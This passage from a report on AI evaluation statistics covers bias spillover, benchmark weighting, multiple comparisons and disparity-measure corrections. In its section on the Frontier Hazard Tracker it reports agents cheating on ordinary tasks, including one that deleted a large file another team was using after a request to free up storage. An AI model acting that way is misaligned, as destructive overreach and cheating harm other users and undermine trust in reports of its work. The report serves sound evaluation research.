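*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) examined whether reducing a model's gender bias makes its other biases worse, an effect the paper calls *bias spillover*. It used BBQ, the social bias test from the previous section. Half of BBQ's questions are *ambiguous*, so the correct answer is "can't tell", and the other half are clear.

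The researchers trained three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions. Their method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to give a chosen answer and less likely to give a rejected one. They compared the models before and after training on held-out gender questions and on questions about other attributes, such as age, disability and religion.

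When the two kinds of question were merged, accuracy rose significantly for every attribute in all three models. The separate results for physical appearance were much less reassuring. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Merged | Ambiguous share above which the merged result would be a decline |
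|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 | 78% |

Paraschou and colleagues' results are not a strict case of Simpson's Paradox, though they write that their findings "align with" it. Accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose on the other, whereas a reversal would require it to fall on both kinds and rise when they are merged. The merged figure is an average of the two changes, so they partly cancel, as the race effects do in GPT-3.5's résumé scores. For Llama, (−14.34 + 20.25) / 2 = 2.96, almost exactly the reported gain.

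The remedy depends on whether this is a true reversal. In a true reversal, giving both versions of the model the same mix of questions would fix the merged comparison. These versions already had nearly the same mix, so the loss on ambiguous questions shows up only if researchers report those questions separately or give them more weight. If 60% of the questions had been ambiguous instead of 50%, Llama's merged result for physical appearance would have shown a decline.

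The mix differed slightly for Mistral, which often failed to answer in the required format before training. The researchers calculated accuracy only from valid answers, and before training Mistral gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance and 714 of the 788 clear ones. If both kinds of question had counted equally, its merged gain would have been 7.1 points instead of 6.45. Excluding invalid answers can give models different mixes even on the same test, though the effect here is small.

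The study's practical warning still holds, because Llama also became significantly less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.63 points) and disability (by 3.98 points), while its merged results improved for both. This may be because training made the model more likely to name a person on these questions instead of saying that it couldn't tell, which helps when the question is clear and hurts when it is ambiguous. But accuracy on ambiguous questions rose for most other attributes, so training did not have this effect for every attribute.

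The averaging rule also helps check published tables. For Qwen before training, the table of ambiguous questions lists 83.33% accuracy on transgender identity, the same as the merged figure. Accuracy on the clear questions was 70.37%, so accuracy on the ambiguous ones should have been about 96.3%. The 83.33% is therefore probably a misprint, and the gain on the ambiguous questions was probably less than one point, not the 13.66 points the table implies.

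### Rankings by subject and skill

Benchmarks of general ability also combine categories in which different models lead. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions in 10 languages from 54 benchmarks. A model labels each question by subject, by the skill it requires (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open models on about 33,000 of the English questions and ranked the models within each category.

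In BenchHub, the median difference between a model's best and worst rank was 5 places across the six broad subjects, 3 places across the three skills and 2 places across the two cultural categories. At least part of this pattern may come from granularity alone, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of categories. The medians by themselves therefore don't show that subject matters most.

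Another of their measures avoids this problem. For pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points, the researchers averaged the size of the difference within each category, ignoring which model was ahead. The median pair differed by 1.24 points overall, but by 4.70 points in a typical subject, 5.02 in a typical skill and 4.49 in a typical cultural category. By this measure, the three ways of sorting questions reveal about equally large differences between models that look similar overall.

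The order of the models also reversed between science and "art and sports" for 31 of the 105 pairs (29.5%). The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance and the labels contain errors. In validation, the labeling model got the subject right 87% of the time.

To measure how the mix affects overall scores, the researchers repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject mixes of two other evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. On the English questions, a model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.39 points on average, and by 4.95 points for the most affected model. In just over half of the comparisons, the mix significantly changed where a model tended to rank. But with 100 simulated tests per mix, even small shifts can be statistically significant, and the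 researchers acknowledge that the broad order of the leaderboard can stay the same. The mix seems to matter mainly for choosing between models whose scores are already close.

The smaller Qwen3-30B came first on a test built for a legal chatbot, ahead of the larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which had won the test balanced by subject. Some leaderboards now let users choose how much each kind of case counts.

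In all the comparisons so far, models answer the same questions, but comparisons between languages often use different ones. The English version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, consists mostly of questions about the humanities and social sciences. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model could therefore do better in Korean than in English in every subject and still have a lower overall score in Korean, which would be a true case of Simpson's paradox.

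### Can one number show whether an average is representative?

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number alongside a model's accuracy. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how well the overall score represents the model's performance across a benchmark's categories. To calculate it, let $w_i$ be category $i$'s share of the questions, $s_i$ the model's score there, and $\mu$ the case-weighted average. The first step measures how close each category's score is to the average:

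$$K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

$K_i$ is 1 for a category exactly at the average and falls toward 0 as the category moves away. The constant $b$ sets how quickly it falls. It equals 1.4826 times the median distance of the category scores from their own median, or 0.02 if that is larger. The second step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results to add up to 1:

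$$p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}$$

HARMONY is the *entropy* of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its maximum for $k$ categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is near 1 when the categories are similar in size and score, and lower when a few categories dominate or some scores are far from the average. It also depends on the category scheme. Applying the formula to the 1,000 invented safety requests from the beginning of the report gives:

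| Scheme | Gap | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 point | 0.96 |
| Language | 38 points | 0.39 |
| Topic and language | 48 points | 0.66 |

Splitting the language categories by topic widens the gap but raises HARMONY, mainly because the large English category becomes two. HARMONY also depends little on the size of a gap, because $b$ grows with the spread of the scores. If the gap between English and Swahili were 4 points instead of 38, HARMONY would still be 0.39. If a model had the same accuracy in two categories, one with 90% of the questions and the other with 10%, HARMONY would be only 0.47, even though the average would match the accuracy in both. A low value is therefore a reason to look at the category results, but it doesn't prove that they differ much.

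Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo) on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped questions on which it gave similar probabilities to the possible answers, instead of using the benchmarks' own categories. This can uncover groupings that human designers missed, but two models' values on the same benchmark then come from different category schemes. The researchers found a similar overall pattern when they used fixed groupings based on the questions' text.

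They then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were very similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks where HARMONY was already high, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It often shifted significantly on benchmarks where HARMONY was low, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. But the share of questions removed ranged from 5% for the most even benchmarks to 50% for the least even, and removing more questions would tend to move scores further anyway, so the researchers ran a separate check on the removal rate.

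HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model performs across categories, rose with model size for Gemma and OLMo but fell for Qwen and Llama. A model with a better average therefore doesn't necessarily perform more evenly.

### Different tasks, different winners

Differences between kinds of task can be far larger than the few points in BenchHub. The research group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found that the leading models had horizons of about an hour or more on many reasoning and programming benchmarks, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the gap still shows that a single time horizon means little unless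 the kind of task is stated. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focuses on abilities relevant to AI research and development and warns that these are getting harder to measure.

Recent comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models also depend on the tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the full index but trailed it on the software engineering benchmarks. Epoch also tested models on work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and these two models tied in the October round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

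*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round with six models, including newer versions of both models in the title. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

| Tasks | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's full index | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Software engineering part of the index | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Fable 5.1: 167 |
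| Epoch's own work, October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |

The top two rows could come from reweighting a common set of results, although the proof above doesn't strictly apply because Epoch fits a statistical model to the benchmark scores instead of averaging them. The work tasks are a different set of cases. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. The work tasks required models to gather context and use tools, and reweighting a benchmark that leaves out such work can't show which model does it better. But the tasks come from a single research organization, and the same two models might not tie at a law firm or hospital.

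GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses another mix. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact and excluded others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it "bad" at software engineering, so the overall winner may be a poor choice for a company that wants a model mostly for programming. Results for a single field are also imprecise, because each field has only about 19 tasks on average. If each task were simply passed or failed, a 50% pass rate on 19 tasks would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

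### What an average cheating rate implies about scenarios

Readers can sometimes use the same arithmetic to learn about categories with unpublished results. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deleted a large file another team was using after a user asked it to free up space in shared file storage.

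The score is the average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The tracker's front page lists only these averages, so we can't tell from it whether the models rank in the same order in every scenario. But every model faces the same scenarios with the same weights, so the averages limit how much the order can vary between scenarios.

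Flash's average of 62.8% over 25 scenarios means that its cheating rates add up to 1,570 points, while Astra's add up to 20. A single scenario can contribute at most 100 points to the difference of 1,550, so Flash must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 scenarios. Its poor result therefore can't come from a few unusual tasks.

The comparison between Astra and Neon is much less certain. Neon's rates add up to 200 points, 180 more than Astra's, and two scenarios alone could account for that difference. Neon could have cheated in nearly every run of those two and no more often than Astra in the other 23, or it could have cheated a little more often in all 25. A developer would respond to the first pattern by fixing two specific weaknesses, and to the second by looking for a general problem in how it trained the model.

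## How splitting creates differences that are not there

Splitting categories can create a measured gap where no true one exists, though it can never narrow a true gap. Small categories have imprecise measured rates, so the highest and lowest move apart even if the true rates are equal. Evaluators who test many categories will also find some differences by chance, however large the categories are.

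### Why measured gaps grow as groups shrink

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone, and evaluators test it on 5,000 cases divided equally among several groups. The true gap is zero under any scheme. But each group's measured accuracy has its own random error, and the measured gap is the distance between the luckiest group and the unluckiest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gap for K groups of n cases is roughly

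$$E[\text{gap}] \approx d_K \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of one group's accuracy. The constant $d_K$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Groups | Cases per group | Standard error | $d_K$ | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.33 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 250 | 2.5 points | 3.73 | 9.4 points |
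| 50 | 100 | 4.0 points | 4.50 | 18.0 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 points | 5.02 | 28.4 points |

Going from 5 groups to 100 makes the expected gap between the highest and lowest groups almost ten times as large. Smaller groups account for a factor of 4.5. Having more groups accounts for the other factor of 2.2, because the extremes of 100 draws are further apart than the extremes of five.

When a category is small, a few cases can produce a gap that looks serious. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a content moderation system and found that it wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of 7.97 percentage points. With one fewer mistake among the 12, the rates would have been nearly equal, at 8.3% and 8.7%. The difference was not significant, but a simulation estimated that the audit had only about an 11% chance of detecting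 a real difference of that size, so the result is very weak evidence either way.

### Measures of disparity that overstate it

The gap is one of several ways to summarize how much a model's results vary between groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) listed the measures that researchers and fairness software were using, and added the variance to the list.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
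|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest group result minus the lowest (the gap) |
| Max-min ratio | Highest group result divided by the lowest |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance of any group from the average of the groups |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance of the groups from that average |
| Variance | Sum of the squared distances from that average, divided by the number of groups minus one |
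| Generalized entropy index | An inequality measure from economics, based on each group's ratio to the average |

They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and every measure overstated the true disparity. This makes comparisons between attributes unreliable. Suppose an auditor divides the 5,000 cases above into 15 age groups, and separately into 40 language groups. The expected gap is about 8 points for age and 15 for language, although the model treats everyone equally. The auditor might then spend months working on a language disparity that does not exist.

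For most of these measures there is no simple formula for the size of the error, but there is one for the variance. Let $\mu_k$ be group k's true accuracy, $Y_k$ its measured accuracy and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, with bars for averages over the K groups. The sum of squared distances from the average is

$$\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 = \sum_k Y_k^2 - K\bar{Y}^2$$

The expected value of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. So the expected value of $Y_k^2$ is $\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$, and if the groups' errors are independent, the expected value of $\bar{Y}^2$ is $\bar{\mu}^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$. Substituting both gives

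$$E\left[\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2\right] = \sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

Dividing by K − 1 turns the left side into the expected measured variance:

$$E[V(Y)] = V(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

The measured variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. If there are 100 groups of 50 and true accuracy is 80% in every group, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

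The correction is to estimate each group's sampling variance, subtract the average of these estimates from the measured variance between groups, and report zero if the result is negative. This requires only each group's result and size. Lum and colleagues trace the method to work by the statistician William Cochran in 1954.

### Why resampling needs a second correction

The corrected variance is still an estimate, so it needs an interval. Evaluators often calculate one with the *bootstrap*. They draw cases at random from each group's data, putting each case back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. They repeat this many times, calculate the variance each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

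Lum and colleagues found that these intervals are far too high, even with the correction. The original sample already differs from the truth by chance, and each resample then differs from the original sample by chance as well. If $Y_k^*$ is a group's accuracy in a resample and $n_k$ is its size, its total sampling variance is

$$\text{Var}(Y_k^*) = \left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right) \times \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k}$$

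This error is almost twice the sampling variance of the original result, so subtracting that variance only once leaves about half of the error. The *double-corrected* estimator subtracts the full amount from each resample, using $Y_k^*$ in place of the unknown $\mu_k$.

The method was tested on 5,000 simulated cases in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 cases each or ranged from 10 to 90 cases, and accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which the 95% interval contained the true variance, which should be about 95%.

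| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In every simulation where the model treated all groups equally, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero, so an auditor using them would have wrongly reported a disparity.

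Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult income dataset, which has 1994 census records for 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its *true positive rate*, the share of actual high earners it identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny. People over 85 made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them counted toward the rate. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data no longer established whether the model treated the groups differently.

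The correction can fail in the smallest groups. If a model gets every case in a group right, or every case wrong, the usual formula estimates that group's standard error as zero, so the correction subtracts nothing. This always happens in a group of one, and many combinations of race and age in the Adult data contain only one person. The simulated groups had at least 10 cases each, so the good results in the table may not hold for groups this small.

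*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that developers who train a model to shrink every measured disparity will make it less accurate by correcting disparities that are only noise. It proposes counting only the part of each disparity that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A group 12 points behind the rest would count as 2 points behind if the interval ran from 2 to 22, and as 0 if it ran from −3 to 27, because that interval includes zero.

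Counting a group's difference as zero when its interval includes zero removes most false alarms but creates a bias in the other direction. The overall score is the average over all groups, so splitting the data into many small groups with wide intervals adds zeros and makes the model look fairer. Collecting less data has the same effect.

### Eight defendants in a test set of 1,235

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an extreme example of small groups determining a result. One of the study's datasets was COMPAS, criminal justice records that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. Narla trained several models on it and compared six racial groups.

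One of the measures was the *equalized odds difference*. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), here the share of people who reoffended whom the model had predicted would, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model had wrongly predicted would. The measure is usually the larger of the two gaps between groups:

$$EOD = \max\left(\max_k TPR_k - \min_k TPR_k,\ \ \max_k FPR_k - \min_k FPR_k\right)$$

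One model had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible value. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the difference fell to 0.296. This removed seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, 8 of the 1,235 people in the test set. A rate for one person can only be 0% or 100%, so that person's group will almost always have the highest or lowest rate.

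The same eight people also changed the answer to the study's main question, which was whether a standard method of adjusting decision thresholds makes models fairer. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of people each model predicted would reoffend.

| Model | All groups, before and after | Groups of 30 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
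| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

The method seems to harm two of the three models when all groups are included, but it helps all three when only the larger groups are compared. The figures 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 are 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7, as we would expect if the gap was between seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Gradient boosting's apparent 29-point improvement could therefore come from changed predictions for two people.

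Leaving out the small groups gives a more stable number, but it removes the people an audit is most likely to overlook. Lum and colleagues object that it may further marginalize already marginalized groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a fairness measure should not improve merely because someone drops data about a group. This problem would be common, because they count 2,592 intersectional groups from a modest list of attributes relevant in Europe, and most of these would be tiny in any test set.

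They make a similar objection to weighting each group's disparity by its share of the data, as Kearns and colleagues did in their work on fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If evaluators collect more data until the group makes up 20%, its weighted disparity rises to 0.14, although the model hasn't changed. This gives a developer who wants a good score a reason not to collect more data on the group.

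Himmelreich and colleagues would rather keep every group and decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" accepts a model unless the data show that its accuracy falls below a standard for some group, and a "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard for every group. Suppose the standard is 70% and the model gets 16 of 20 cases right for one group. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the model's accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The optimist would accept the model on this evidence and the pessimist would not, which gives the developer a reason to test more people from that group.

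Data on one defendant can't establish how a model treats Native Americans, whatever rule evaluators use. Evaluators can use partial pooling, which combines a small group's data with the average of the other groups. But they should also state that they have barely tested the group, because a reader who sees only the 0.296 wouldn't know that.

### False findings from many comparisons

Testing each category for statistical significance guards against mistaking one noisy result for a real difference, but the protection weakens as the number of tests grows. At the usual 5% level, a test of a category with no true difference correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. If m tests are independent and there are no true differences, all of them find nothing with probability $0.95^m$. The probability of at least one false finding is therefore

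$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

If there are no real differences and evaluators run one independent test per category at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64% for 20 categories and 90% for 44. The expected number of false findings is 1 for 20 categories and 2.2 for 44. If the evaluators instead compare every pair of 20 categories, they run 190 tests and can expect between 9 and 10 false findings.

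More data would not make false differences less common. With more examples in each category, chance differences get smaller, but so does the difference that counts as significant, so each test still gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The probability of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual tests, so it stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

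### Which findings survive in a résumé audit

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) used this correction in an audit of 13 model versions on eight AI platforms, all free to use in mid-2025. Each model scored three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100. The résumés were for senior jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and the names on them suggested Black, Hispanic or white men or women. Webster compared each group's average score with the same model's scores for the same résumé without a name. Six groups and three résumés make 18 comparisons per model, so the corrected threshold was 0.05/18 = 0.0028.

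Webster's tables list at least 60 differences that were significant at the usual 5% level, out of 234 comparisons. If names had no effect, we would expect about 12. Only 14 differences meet the corrected threshold:

| Model | Résumé | Groups | Change from the score without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fast version | Fraud | All except white women | −17.1 to −23.8 |
| Gemini, fast version | HR | White men | −14.9 |
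| LeChat, fast version | HR | Black, Hispanic and white men | −3.8, −4.7 and −6.3 |
| DeepSeek, slow version | Finance | Black men and white women | −7.3 and −6.1 |
| Claude, fast version | Finance | Hispanic women | +6.2 |
| ChatGPT, fast version | Fraud | Hispanic men | −5.3 |
| DeepSeek, fast version | HR | Black women | +1.0 |

Webster also lists ChatGPT's slow version on the finance résumé and Claude on the HR résumé among the results that survive correction. But their smallest p-values in the tables are 0.02 and 0.01, well above the threshold.

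A result can survive for one group and not for another even when the model treats the two almost identically. DeepSeek's slow version lowered white women's finance scores by 6.1 points, which survives, and white men's by 6.0 points, which doesn't. It lowered the scores of all six groups by between 5.5 and 7.3 points, which suggests a penalty for having a name at all rather than a bias against white women.

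The results within a row are also not independent, because Webster compared all six groups with the same few scores for the unnamed résumé. If those scores happened to be high, every group would seem to face a penalty. The five results for Gemini on the fraud résumé are therefore weaker evidence than five independent findings, although drops of around 20 points are hard to explain by chance. The correction also covers each model's 18 tests separately, not all 234 together. Across 13 models it still allows an average of up to 0.65 false findings, so one of the 14 findings could well be false.

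### Choosing categories after seeing the results

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if evaluators know how many comparisons they have made, which can be many more than the number of tests they report. Suppose they look at results for 20 categories and test only the one that differs most from the rest. That category will be significant whenever any of the 20 would have been, so their single test has a 64% chance of a false finding, not 5%.

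Evaluators may not realize that they have chosen among possible splits. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem if the details of that analysis depend on the data. An evaluator might see low scores for users in their sixties and decide to compare people over 60 with everyone else. With different data, the same evaluator might have drawn the line at 50 or split the users by language. Each decision can seem sensible, but a significance test assumes that the comparison would have been the same whatever the data looked like.

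People can also choose categories to hide a difference. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone can make an unfair algorithm look fair by selecting which attributes to report. It treats this as a form of *p-hacking*, which means searching through analyses for one that gives the desired result.

The problem grows when AI models do the searching. Madras, Wang and colleagues studied systems in which one model proposes and checks patterns in another model's behavior, such as how often it draws an orange cat when asked for a cat in a kitchen (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, 2026). They found that existing search methods had a *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported findings that are false, of 40% to 95%.

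One safeguard is to choose the categories using part of the data and check them on the rest. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a procedure, JANUS, that does this for patterns in a model's errors. JANUS shuffles the category labels at random to see how large a difference can arise by chance, selects the categories whose differences are larger than that, and checks whether each difference reappears in the rest of the data.

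In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in documents full of tables. Its error rate was higher when the answer took three lookups instead of one, by 67 points in the data used to find this pattern and by 48 points in the data used to check it. Such a drop is common because chance usually inflates a pattern that was selected for its size, though one of the weaker patterns in the same test grew.

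The second check reduces false findings but doesn't eliminate them. Repantis and colleagues simulated an audit of 41 properties with no real patterns. JANUS selected at least one property in 23% of simulations, and at least one passed the second check in 8.5%.

### What correction costs in missed effects

A stricter threshold also screens out some real differences. Suppose a model's true accuracy for one group differs from a known standard by three standard errors (17 points for a group of 50 in the first example). A single test at the 5% level would detect this about 85% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would lower that to about 50% for 18 tests and about 32% for 100 tests.

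The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate rather than the chance of any false finding. Evaluators rank the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accept the first k results. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that in large samples the procedure works for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is binary, such as correct or incorrect.

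The choice of correction can greatly change how many results count as significant. In Webster's audit, one of Claude's 18 results is significant after the Bonferroni correction. Nine would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the ninth-smallest p-value is about 0.02 and the limit at that rank is 0.05 × 9/18 = 0.025. Webster rejected Benjamini–Hochberg because it tolerates some false positives, which seemed wrong for accusations of bias. A developer deciding what to investigate next might prefer the longer list, since a false lead only means some extra testing.

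When Madras and colleagues added a related procedure to the existing search methods, the false discovery rate fell to around their 10% target, but the methods lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Their own method, DISCO, recovered some of these by adjusting to the number of patterns it tested, instead of requiring researchers to fix a maximum in advance.

With a small sample, a careful procedure may miss real differences. Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, and it confirmed none of the 41 properties they examined. They then simulated an audit of the same size in which one property did raise the error rate. JANUS confirmed a 15-point increase in only 3.8% of simulations, and it took an increase of about 46 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. The model's errors on LongBench v2 could therefore follow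 patterns that matter to users but are too weak to detect with 115 questions.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys which found that auditors who ignore estimation error both mistake random variation for bias and overlook small but real disparities in large groups. A fixed rule such as "investigate any gap above 10 points" leads to both mistakes. If a model is 80% accurate on each of two groups, and each group has 50 cases, the measured accuracies will differ by more than 10 points about a fifth of the time. With 10,000 cases per group, an auditor using the same rule would ignore a 3-point difference, even though that is more than five standard errors.

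## How the number of harm categories sets a safety score

The overall refusal rate of 85.4% at the beginning of the report was the same under every category scheme because the 1,000 requests already existed when the evaluators sorted them. Designers of safety benchmarks often draw up a list of harms first and then collect the same number of prompts for each leaf category. A harm divided into ten leaf categories therefore has ten times as much influence on the overall score as a harm left undivided.

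Suppose a benchmark has $L$ leaf categories of equal size, and $L_h$ of them belong to one harm. That harm's weight is $w = L_h/L$. If the model scores $s_h$ on the harm and $s_r$ on average across the rest, its overall score is

$$S = w\,s_h + (1-w)\,s_r$$

If the designers divide the harm more finely, its weight rises to $w'$. As long as the added prompts are about as hard as the old ones, the overall score changes by

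$$S' - S = (w' - w)(s_h - s_r)$$

Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests about fraud and 90% of all others. On a benchmark with 44 harm categories of equal size, fraud makes up 1/44, or 2.3%, of the requests, and the model's overall refusal rate is 89.1%. If the designers split fraud into ten categories of that same size, the benchmark has 53 categories, fraud makes up 10/53, or 18.9%, of the requests, and the same model's refusal rate is 82.5%.

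### Ten datasets and 44 topics

The number 44 comes from *SORRY-Bench*, in which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which harms earlier safety tests had covered. They had GPT-4 sort the unsafe requests from ten existing sets into a common list of topics. When a request fit no topic, four of the researchers read it and decided whether to add a topic or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes.

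Together, the ten datasets had roughly three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were also common, while crimes against animals and leaks of personal information were rare. Pooling these datasets would give fraud roughly three times the weight of self-harm, even if no one had decided that fraud mattered more.

Xie and colleagues weighted 44 topics equally by collecting ten requests for each, and had to write many new requests for the neglected topics. They also argued for narrow topics because these let each company ignore the results it considers irrelevant. For example, some companies want their models to give legal advice and others don't. A broad category such as "illegal activities" also means different things in different countries, since hate speech can be a crime in Germany and legally protected in the United States.

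These are good reasons to report results for narrow topics, but they don't justify giving each topic the same weight in a total. Self-harm makes up 1/44 of the benchmark because the researchers left it whole, but they could reasonably have separated suicide from eating disorders. Ten requests are also very few for judging a topic by itself, since the standard error is 16 percentage points at a refusal rate of 50%.

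Designers can also make categories unequal on purpose. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, tested how models respond to harmful combinations of images and text in Korean. They used the same number of cases in each of 11 categories of general risk, but between 45 and 157 pairs, each with an image and a basic question, in each category of risk specific to Korea, to reflect what is sensitive in Korean society. In a case-weighted average, the largest Korea-specific category would count about three and a half times as much as the smallest, a deliberate weighting that readers may still dispute.

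### A scheme with 314 leaf categories

The number of categories matters more when some harms are divided into dozens of specific categories and others have only one. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes a scheme with four levels. The researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They recorded each specific risk as its own category, which gave 314 categories at the most detailed level, and grouped these into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

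Under this method, the wording of a single policy can give a harm more weight in the score. OpenAI and Google both prohibited unqualified legal, medical and financial advice. But Google's policy for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services, which no other developer's policy did, so the scheme has two more leaf categories for advice.

| Top-level category | Leaf categories | Share of a score that weights leaves equally |
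|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 38 | 12% |
| Content safety risks | 79 | 25% |
| Societal risks | 52 | 17% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 145 | 46% |

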